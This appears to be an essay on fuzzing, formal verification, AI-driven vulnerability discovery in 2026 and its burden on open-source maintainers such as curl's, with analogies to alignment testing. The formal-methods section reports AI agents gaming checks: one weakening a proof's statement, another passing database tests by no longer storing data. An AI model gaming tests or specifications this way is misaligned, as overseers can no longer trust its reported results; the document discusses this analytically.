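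The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, lost about a year of effective fuzzing this way. At the end of 2022, OpenSSL, a library that curl's harnesses needed, stopped building in OSS-Fuzz. Some of the harnesses still worked, so the build as a whole didn't fail, and the developers didn't notice the problem until a security review. They fixed it in early 2024.

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers. GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years, but it had two active fuzzers, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they covered about 19% of its code. The researcher blames both missing harnesses and false confidence. He writes that many developers are not security experts, and that once they have enrolled a project they may feel it is "protected by Google" and forget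 about it, even if its build fails and nothing is being tested.

The count of 1,300 projects therefore overstates adoption, because it includes projects where the fuzzer has been broken for months as well as projects where developers read every report. An alignment team that sets up automated tests for each new model could likewise count tests that no longer work. If a change in the model's tools stops half the tests from reaching the behavior they were written for, the results may still look good.

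### AI-written harnesses

AI can now write and repair harnesses. Google began using language models to write them in 2023. A year and a half later, SC Media reported that the new harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and found 26 vulnerabilities. Google said it could not have found those vulnerabilities without the new harnesses.

By 2026 a model could set up a whole fuzzing campaign. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a test on zlib, a widely used compression library. The security company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for a dangerous class of bugs and didn't tell it how. The model chose fuzzing over reading the code, which was so well reviewed that reading it seemed a waste of effort. It wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points, collected seeds from existing tests, and compiled unusual versions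 of zlib to reach code that the standard version leaves out. Trail of Bits estimates that this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The model found several bugs, even though OSS-Fuzz was already testing zlib. The company did the work with OpenAI and was withholding details until the maintainers fixed the bugs, so outsiders could not yet judge how serious they were.

Trail of Bits found that the hard part was deciding what to report. Early on, the model produced a real crash that could only happen if another program used zlib in an extremely unlikely way. It recorded the crash as unreachable and moved on. Weaker models tend to report such crashes. The company warns that an agent will produce "mountains of noise with high confidence" without strict rules about what counts as a finding.

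In *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, the security team FuzzingBrain says it generated 472 harnesses in two weeks in 2026 for 58 libraries connected with Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser. The team reported 30 vulnerabilities and dropped another 52 crashes after its own checks. Before reporting a crash, it reproduces the crash twice, once with the harness and once by calling the library as an ordinary program would, and compares it with what the library's maintainers say they regard as a security threat. By its own count, fewer than 5% of its reports are false positives.

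That helps explain how Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, can credit OSS-Fuzz with a "near-zero false positive rate" while FuzzingBrain threw away most of its crashes. Established harnesses have had years of corrections that new ones lack, though some mistakes remain. When FuzzingBrain audited 586 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, it submitted 53 corrections, and one of the repaired harnesses revealed a bug that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. If AI makes new harnesses easy to create, people or other AI systems will have to sort through more of the crashes they produce.

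Someone also has to fix the bugs. FFmpeg, a video library that OSS-Fuzz has tested for many years, had 57 open issues from the service in August 2025, including 17 security vulnerabilities. A developer who signs as Michael wrote to the project's mailing list, in *fuzzer and security issues*, that the continuous stream of security issues was one reason its next release was late. In the same message he asked for volunteers, and he didn't dispute that the bugs were real.

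Google is now trying to automate the fixes as well. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached AI-written patches to some of its reports on memory errors in C and C++ programs. Kilian and Ingram write that the system checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and doesn't break the project's other tests. During the trial period, Google's engineers also review every patch, because many maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more time to review than they were worth. Projects that restrict AI-written code don't receive the patches. Maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, and Kilian and Ingram's announcement doesn't give figures on how often they accept one.

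Alignment researchers could use the same kind of help. To test whether an AI agent deletes files it shouldn't, someone has to build a simulated workplace, connect the agent to it and record what happens. A coding agent can do much of that work. A recording of the agent deleting the files would be harder to dismiss than a warning that it might. The researchers would still have to decide whether the situation could arise in real use, as with the unlikely crash in zlib. They might also need many runs to confirm the result, because a model can behave differently given the same input.

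## Formal methods: proofs and the cost of stating what to prove

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do, and for proving or exhaustively checking that it does. They can show that a program works on every input, while a fuzzer can only show that it fails on some input, even after a year without crashes. For decades, formal methods took so much expert work that few developers tried them. AI has recently made the proofs take far less work, but people still have to decide what to prove, and in alignment that may be the hardest part.

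### One lock, checked two ways

Suppose two programs share a printer, and each follows these instructions:

```
1. wait until lock = free
2. set lock = taken
3. print
4. set lock = free
```

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Here it might be "the two programs never print at the same time". The instructions can break this rule. Program A sees that the lock is free. Before A reaches step 2, program B also sees that the lock is free. Both then set it to taken and print.

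Tests could miss this for years, because it happens only if B looks during the tiny gap between A's first two steps. A model checker finds it almost at once. The program takes a description of the design and tries the possible steps in every order until it has visited every state the design can reach. If a state breaks the specification, the model checker reports the steps that led there.

The usual fix is to merge steps 1 and 2 into a single step that nothing can interrupt. The design then has five reachable states. Either neither program has the lock, or one of the two has it and is printing or about to release it. The model checker visits all five and finds none in which both programs are printing.

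A proof can cover any number of programs. It shows that exactly one program has the lock when it is taken, and none when it is free. This is true at the start. A program can take the lock only when it is free, so the number of holders goes from zero to one as the lock changes to taken. Releasing the lock reverses both changes, and no other step affects either. So two programs can never hold the lock together, even if a thousand share the printer. In a machine-checked proof, someone writes such an argument in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, and software confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic.

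However, a lock that always reads "taken" also meets the specification, because no program ever prints. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) distinguishes safety properties, which define what a system is allowed to do, from liveness properties, which define what it must eventually do. The printer also needs a liveness property, such as "every program that asks to print eventually does". The repaired lock lacks this property, because A could keep releasing the lock and taking it again before B can take it. Neither property covers the case where A crashes while holding the lock, because the description of the design leaves out crashes.

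### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The best-known demonstration that formal methods work on real software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so a bug there can undermine everything else. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that their kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as its specification describes.

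Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which about 9 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse and 11 into work specific to seL4. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C in the kernel. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

In return, they found 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and a port to another type of processor had found only 16. Many were typing mistakes, but a lot of them could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The finished proof rules out crashes and endless loops if the compiler, the hardware and some unverified code work correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the unverified C code consists of 1,200 lines that start up the machine.

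CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, has also held up well in testing. seL4's website quotes researchers who spent about six processor-years testing it. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they had found no wrong translations.

The proof also made some changes to the kernel laborious. One small feature took a day to add and less than a week to re-verify. Another changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, so re-verification took about a person-year, which few commercial teams could accept.

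The first version of the specification took only about four person-months to write. While trying to prove that a detailed design met it, the team made some 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design, about half of them because of real bugs. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof can't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. Their work built on an established family of kernels, so they began with a good idea of what theirs should do.

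### Why most developers stayed away

Reid, Church and colleagues (2020), in *Towards making formal methods normal*, informally estimated that well under 1% of software developers used formal verification. In the same year, 130 formal methods experts answered a questionnaire about what kept industry from using these methods more, and each could choose up to 12 reasons.

| Reason | Share of experts |
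|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods fit poorly into industry's design process | 66.9% |
| They are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers don't know about them | 57.7% |
| They cost too much, with no immediate benefit that people can see | 26.9% |

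The experts may have underrated the cost of formal methods, since people who have built careers on a technique are likely to think that others need more training in it. Fewer than 8% of the experts thought that formal methods focused on the wrong problems. When asked about profitability, only 15% said that formal methods paid off immediately, while 59% said they paid off in the medium and long term. A developer with a release next week might reasonably decide not to use them.

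People closer to industrial work mention money and time more often. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* questioned 31 people at nine American organizations involved in aerospace, including Boeing, NASA and the aviation regulator. The main barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment, meaning contracts, schedules and staff changes. In interviews for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), practitioners generally valued the guarantees, but some thought them worth the effort only in specific situations. Practitioners also disliked adding annotations, extra statements in the code that help the tool complete a proof, because writing them takes a thorough understanding of how proofs work. Oliveira (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, found steep learning curves and poor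 usability even in languages designed for verification.

Reid and colleagues, most of them at Google, doubted that telling developers to care more about correctness would help. They proposed that a tool's benefits should justify the time spent on it every week, and suspected that much formal verification would not meet that standard even over a year. Their solution was to start from tests, which developers already write. One of their examples checks that if `a` and `b` are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, then `a*b` is between 1 and 1,000,000. An ordinary testing tool tries some random pairs. Their prototype could use the same few lines to prove the result for all million pairs, so a developer could choose between a quick test and a proof without writing anything new.

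This approach does not prove that a whole program is correct. Reid and colleagues accepted this limit because accurate, detailed specifications are extremely rare. They thought this was because teams often get little value from maintaining one. They had not yet tested whether developers found the prototype usable.

### Where formal methods took hold

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, came to formal methods through one engineer's persistence and the discovery of a serious bug. The engineer, Chris Newcombe, had evaluated TLA+, a language for describing designs so that a model checker can examine them, but his colleagues had almost no spare time to try it. Then the designer of DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers, learned TLA+ and described the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a sequence of failures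 and recoveries that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed the bug, which took at least 35 steps to trigger.

Newcombe then presented TLA+ to other engineers under the title "Debugging Designs". At first he and his colleagues avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because engineers associated them with impractical methods. By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it. Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers at every level could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks.

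Ten years later, however, Brooker and Desai (2025) reported in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+ as it spread beyond the first teams. Some early users had taught themselves on evenings and weekends, so the estimate of two to three weeks probably described unusually motivated engineers. AWS now also uses P, a language in which developers describe a system as components that send each other messages, which is closer to how they already think about their work. Even so, Brooker and Desai still list the learning curve and the need for specialists among the main barriers.

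AWS has also narrowed the gap between designs and code. Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how they could know the code matched the verified design, and in 2015 the answer was "we do not know". Since 2023, AWS has had a tool that compares a running system's logs with its specification. For some lower-level software, AWS engineers check the code directly, and *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (2020) reports that developers were increasingly writing the specifications themselves. All these accounts come from people who promote formal methods at AWS, and none includes a count of the teams that tried these methods and gave up.

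Chip designers adopted formal methods earlier and more widely. Three of the 130 experts pointed out that hardware companies had used them for years and had virtually no gap between research and industry. A company can't easily correct a chip after selling it. After a division error came to light in its Pentium processor in 1994, Intel set aside $475 million, largely to replace the chips. A chipmaker therefore has much more to gain from a proof than Google, which can fix most of its software quickly.

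Certification can also make a proof worthwhile. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, requires formal verification of the design, and aviation guidance lets manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some tests. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for the second-highest Common Criteria level, or $87 million for seL4, which is far more than 20 person-years of work would cost. But 47% of the experts said that standard certification processes did not properly include formal methods, so in many fields a manufacturer can get little official credit for completing a proof.

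### Proofs written by AI

In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (December 2025), Kleppmann predicted that AI would soon write proofs without human help. He added that programmers could then use AI-written code without reading it, and that proof checkers would reject any invalid proof the AI produced, however plausible.

He was soon right about the proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company Axiom has also formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof filled many thousands of pages. Ordinary researchers can use AI to check their own papers in Lean. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how, and the main requirement is a subscription to a leading AI model.

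Software has followed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all of them already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. The researchers took their specifications from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, much as Reid and colleagues had suggested. A fuzzer would try an image library on millions of files, while Claude had to prove that no file under 64 MB could crash it.

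According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs came to about 180 million lines, 900 times as long as seL4's. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, the compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

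Most of these guarantees are narrower than seL4's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they apply to particular ways of calling each library, on a simplified model of one kind of computer. An image library that never crashed could pass even if it turned every photograph into a black square. The project also doesn't show that the libraries' maintainers will redo the proofs when their code changes and act on any that fail.

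Still, AI has removed much of what kept developers away. They no longer need years of training to write a proof, and nobody has to read 180 million lines, because a program checks them. A person only has to read the statement of what the proof establishes, along with its definitions and assumptions. That is a big advantage over static analysis, where someone has to investigate each warning.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

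Reading the statement can be harder than it sounds. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests how well AI systems translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one system a deliberately false claim: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system's translation looked the same, except that it required `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. Lean would therefore accept a proof of the translated statement, and someone who saw only "verified" would think the original claim had been proved.

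A similar problem can arise with whole papers. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

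With software, the description of the program can be wrong too. Researchers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database whose copies stay in agreement using a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real program.

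Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if specifications remain difficult to write. They write that seL4 took years of expert work on its specification before any proof mattered. That is hard to reconcile with the four person-months that Klein and colleagues reported, even if the team's two further person-years on a prototype are included. But the benchmark results, which come from other researchers, also suggest that specifications are difficult to write.

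Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement it is proving. Agents already exploit gaps in tests. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls one that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. A proof would have stopped it only if somebody had specified that the database must keep its data. Lorica's example of a good specification is that compressing a file and then decompressing it must return the original. Even that needs a second requirement, because a program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies it.

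So easier proofs remove most of the barrier where people already agree on what to prove, as with a famous theorem, a published data format or the absence of crashes. Elsewhere they help less directly. A failed proof can expose a mistake in the specification, as happened hundreds of times with seL4, and AI makes proofs easier to attempt. But a specification can be consistent and provable and still not describe what people wanted, and then only someone who knows what they wanted will notice.

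### Saying what counts as safe

Alignment researchers often lack a statement to prove. The description of the lock already contains everything mentioned in "the two programs never print at the same time". But whether "the assistant never deceives its user" is true depends on what the assistant knows, what the user will take its words to mean and which omissions matter. Nobody has defined all of this precisely enough to check it against the billions of numbers that make up an AI model.

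They could choose something narrower, such as "every factual claim in the assistant's answers is true". But an assistant could meet that condition and still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, just as the stuck lock satisfies its rule by never letting anyone print. If AI makes it easier to search for training methods that meet the condition, researchers will find one sooner, but they won't know any better whether the condition captures honesty. A more powerful search may even be more likely to find a method that meets the condition but trains the assistant to mislead through selective facts.

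Some safety work has clear specifications, especially for the ordinary software around a model. AWS has proved security properties of Cedar, its language for stating who may access what, and of Firecracker, which keeps customers' programs apart on shared machines. An AI company could use similar proofs to show that an agent can't open files it has no permission to read, and having AI write the proofs should make this much less work. The proofs would not cover what the agent does with the files it is allowed to read.

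## AI vulnerability finding in 2026: more discoveries than people can fix

According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the company's models had found 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker might be able to exploit) in open-source software by November 2, 2026. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629. Unlike the developers who ignored static analyzers, many of these maintainers had asked for the reports, and most of the findings that people checked were real bugs. Even so, nearly 90% of the reported bugs had no known patch.

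### A two-month head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it to the public because it considered the model dangerously good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to about 50 partners in its Project Glasswing program. The partners build and maintain software that much of the internet depends on, and Anthropic wanted them to fix its flaws before attackers had anything as capable. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

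According to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare, whose network speeds up and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

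But the head start was short. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model from the same family, for general use with safeguards against misuse. Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but applying didn't always lead to access. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, the data-transfer program that had lost a year of fuzzing to a broken build. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he signed a contract for access and waited weeks without getting it. Eventually someone who already had the model scanned curl for him. The results arrived on May 6, about halfway through the two months.

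### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the model had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms working with Anthropic, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They tried to reproduce each one and rated its severity again. If it was real, they checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the maintainers.

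They judged 1,587 of the 1,752 (90.6%) to be valid, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers. It had reported about 175 of these without the assessment, because some maintainers preferred to get reports directly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gives the dashboard's totals for all severities in May, which can be compared with November's.

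| All severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of reported bugs without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, even as the share with one rose from 6% to 12%.

By November the security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, far above the roughly 70% precision that Coverity had needed to keep its customers reading. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German analysis of the figures, that the firms had reviewed only about 17% of all the findings. The firms also count a bug as valid even if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code.

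Severity was harder for Claude to judge. Of the cases that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Part of this difference probably arises because Anthropic sends the highest-rated findings for review first, and these include many that Claude has overrated. But maintainers still had to read reports that often overstated the severity.

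### Why patches lagged behind

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. It normally allows maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. It was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers also had too much work; several said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly so they had time to design patches. Anthropic also said that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes bugs that are still unpatched.

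The 90-day window can explain only part of the shortfall. By the time of the November figures, more than 90 days had passed for all 1,596 bugs that Anthropic had reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those bugs, only 39% of the bugs would have had a known patch after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

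Anthropic's own review process was also slow. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it hasn't yet had the capacity to report many other confirmed bugs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as saying in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

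Anthropic responded by passing some of the checking to maintainers. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service modeled on OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers enroll their projects for Anthropic to scan, then sort through the results themselves. By the launch, Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once, which moved those reports from its backlog to theirs.

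VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been the most persistent critic of these numbers. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, while findings grew by nearly 12,000. It calls this a "staggering failure".

Cornelißen replies that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard counts every reported bug for which a maintainer has released a fix. VulnCheck's September article gave the dashboard's earlier figure as 421, so by that count maintainers had patched another 208 bugs. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also harsh on maintainers, who had never heard about most of them. VulnCheck has reason to complain about the mismatch, though, because outsiders can check each ledger entry but must take the larger total on trust.

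VulnCheck also noticed that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates had jumped from 2 to about 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs twice. VulnCheck instead took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. VulnCheck's September article has better evidence for this concern, as it found 18 bugs that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

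VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities it credits Anthropic with finding. That might mean the bugs were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them in time, which was the program's purpose.

### Was Mythos really better?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. He called the program a "fantastic PR move" and thought there was "something fishy" about data that Anthropic would not release in detail. He was also puzzled that maintainers had patched almost none of the bugs. One reader suggested that maintainers were overwhelmed, which fits what Anthropic and Stenberg report. Another pointed out that Schneier couldn't know that Mythos was no better without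 the data he was asking for.

Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a conclusion between Schneier's and Anthropic's. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had surged at the same time. A company that spends more on looking for bugs will probably find more of them, even with the same model. Mozilla's tenfold increase may also be partly due to higher spending.

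Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute are consistent with Epoch's findings about exploitation. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, most clearly in simulated multi-step attacks. But attack simulations don't measure how many flaws a model can find in a well-tested library.

Experience with curl gives Schneier some support on finding flaws. In May, Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the AI tools he already used, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous 8 to 10 months. He warned against simply comparing the numbers, because the later tools were searching code in which the easy bugs had already been fixed. In August he reported that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*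 (Fort, 2026) reports that a rival system from the company AISLE then found six confirmed vulnerabilities within days. The article advertises AISLE's product, but the case shows that code can still have vulnerabilities when one tool finds none.

It made little difference to maintainers which model was best. They received reports from many tools and researchers, so they would have been flooded with reports even if Anthropic had never announced Mythos.

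### Companies and volunteers

Companies seemed to be coping much better than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and can propose fixes, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the bugs Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said this was because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who receive a private report and work to an agreed timetable.

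The comparison is rough because the companies used a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic didn't disclose how many flaws the model found for them or how serious they were. The 2,100 patches could cover nearly all of those flaws or only a small fraction that were easy to fix.

Mozilla's experience suggests that the important differences are paid staff and direct access to the model. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it, and they didn't have to wait for an outside report. Many open-source projects had neither. In May, Anthropic had reported 530 confirmed high- or critical-severity bugs and had yet to report another 827, which volunteers couldn't be expected to patch without being told about them.

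Cornelißen thinks that careful checking before a report goes out makes the biggest difference. His team cross-checks every finding and includes a demonstration that others can follow. His small AI-assisted program has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, close to the average of about 7.5 for Anthropic's 5,087 reports, so the number of reports per project can't explain why his did so much better. But he is judging his own program, he may have chosen less busy projects, and his reports may have been older.

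Anthropic's help for open-source projects includes more AI. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations. The credits can pay for an AI to sort reports and draft patches, but they can't pay for another maintainer to decide whether a patch is right.

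### curl's three kinds of flood

During 2025, people sent curl many vulnerability reports that an AI had made up. Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened. But AI was already useful to people who checked its output. In his weekly email of December 13, 2025, Stenberg wrote that two of that week's six reports were "clearly just AI slop", but also that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was about to announce.

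On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports. When it returned in March to HackerOne, the website where it had received them, the made-up reports had largely disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the flood of AI reports. Asked what curl had changed, he replied under his username, bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of the rewards may also have deterred people who sent junk for money, but it can't explain why so many good reports arrived. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they were seeing the same thing.

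Better reports made more work for maintainers. According to Stenberg's slides, a maintainer can quickly reject a report about a nonexistent function but needs hours or days to assess a plausible one. Once curl's team has confirmed a bug, the fix is usually quick. Stenberg cites an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

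If an AI finds that a model deceives people in some situations, alignment researchers may have no quick fix. They may have to retrain the model and then test the new version for other problems.

By May curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, wrote that he was spending almost all his time on them and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. He is paid to work on curl full time, so pay alone doesn't protect a maintainer from overload. During one stretch of October, about ten reports arrived per day (Stenberg's weekly email, October 24, 2026).

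Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that the reports were usually correct, though far too long, and that ignoring real flaws because an AI found them would leave users exposed. One report that autumn revealed a high-severity flaw, only the third in curl since 2021. Stenberg (2026) announced its fix along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

curl changed its rules instead. Since October 26 it has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but writes that the key maintainers were overloaded and that "We must act to survive." A security team had thus accepted some extra risk to its users because it had too many true reports to handle in private.

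In the same month one of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in Anthropic's OSS Scanner. On November 5 the service sent them 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

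The scanner's precision on these reports was 91% counting all real bugs, but 11% counting only vulnerabilities. The first figure is close to the one on Anthropic's dashboard, but the second is more useful to a security team. curl had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. But Stenberg thinks the scanner is "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities, and that many of the bugs it finds are theoretical and no user has ever run into them.

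The team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, sometimes using the scanner's patches but more often working out the fix themselves. Few maintainers use AI tools as much as Stenberg, who also has them review changes to curl's code and advises every project to scan its code with them. But he was considering leaving OSS Scanner if its findings stayed so trivial.

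## How alignment researchers use AI assistants in daily work

curl's maintainers receive AI-written reports whether they want them or not. Alignment researchers have more control over their AI assistants, because they choose what to ask for and can throw the answer away. They now seem to use these assistants heavily, at least for writing code. But most surveys count them together with other engineers and scientists. The evidence about alignment researchers in particular consists of a small survey from 2022, a few company figures and some accounts by individuals.

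### Twenty-two researchers in 2022

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, some people who wanted to build AI tools for alignment work asked researchers in the field how they spent their time and what would help them. Twenty-two people answered.

Respondents who program, including those who do interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), spent by far the most time on coding and debugging. One estimated that this took up 70% to 75% of their interpretability work. Conceptual researchers mostly read, wrote, talked and thought. One spent 45% of their time writing and editing blog posts, often to find out what they thought, and another spent 20% staring into space until ideas came.

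Respondents didn't always spend the most time on the work they considered most important. One spent half their time programming experiments and 15% developing ideas, but thought the ideas probably had the most impact. A tool that doubled this person's programming speed would free a quarter of their time, but wouldn't itself improve their ideas.

Many respondents got their insights from talking to other people, although conversations took up little of their time. That may be why many strongly agreed that they would be more productive if an AI version of their favorite alignment researchers commented on their drafts. They also liked the idea of automatic summaries because they had too much to read. They were less interested in an AI-written copy of the field's main online forum. They themselves suggested coding assistants, better search, and a math specialist that could turn an intuitive idea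 into a precise statement and try to prove it.

Some feared that AI would make writing too easy. One expected more "undigested thoughts", and another worried that people would overlook good ideas from newcomers among the extra text. A third thought the most valuable tools required such capable AI that they would probably arrive too late to matter.

The organizers feared instead that tools for alignment research would also speed up capability research. They planned to keep most of their project private and to tailor the tools to AI safety. But the tools that eventually spread were general coding agents, which capability researchers can use just as well.

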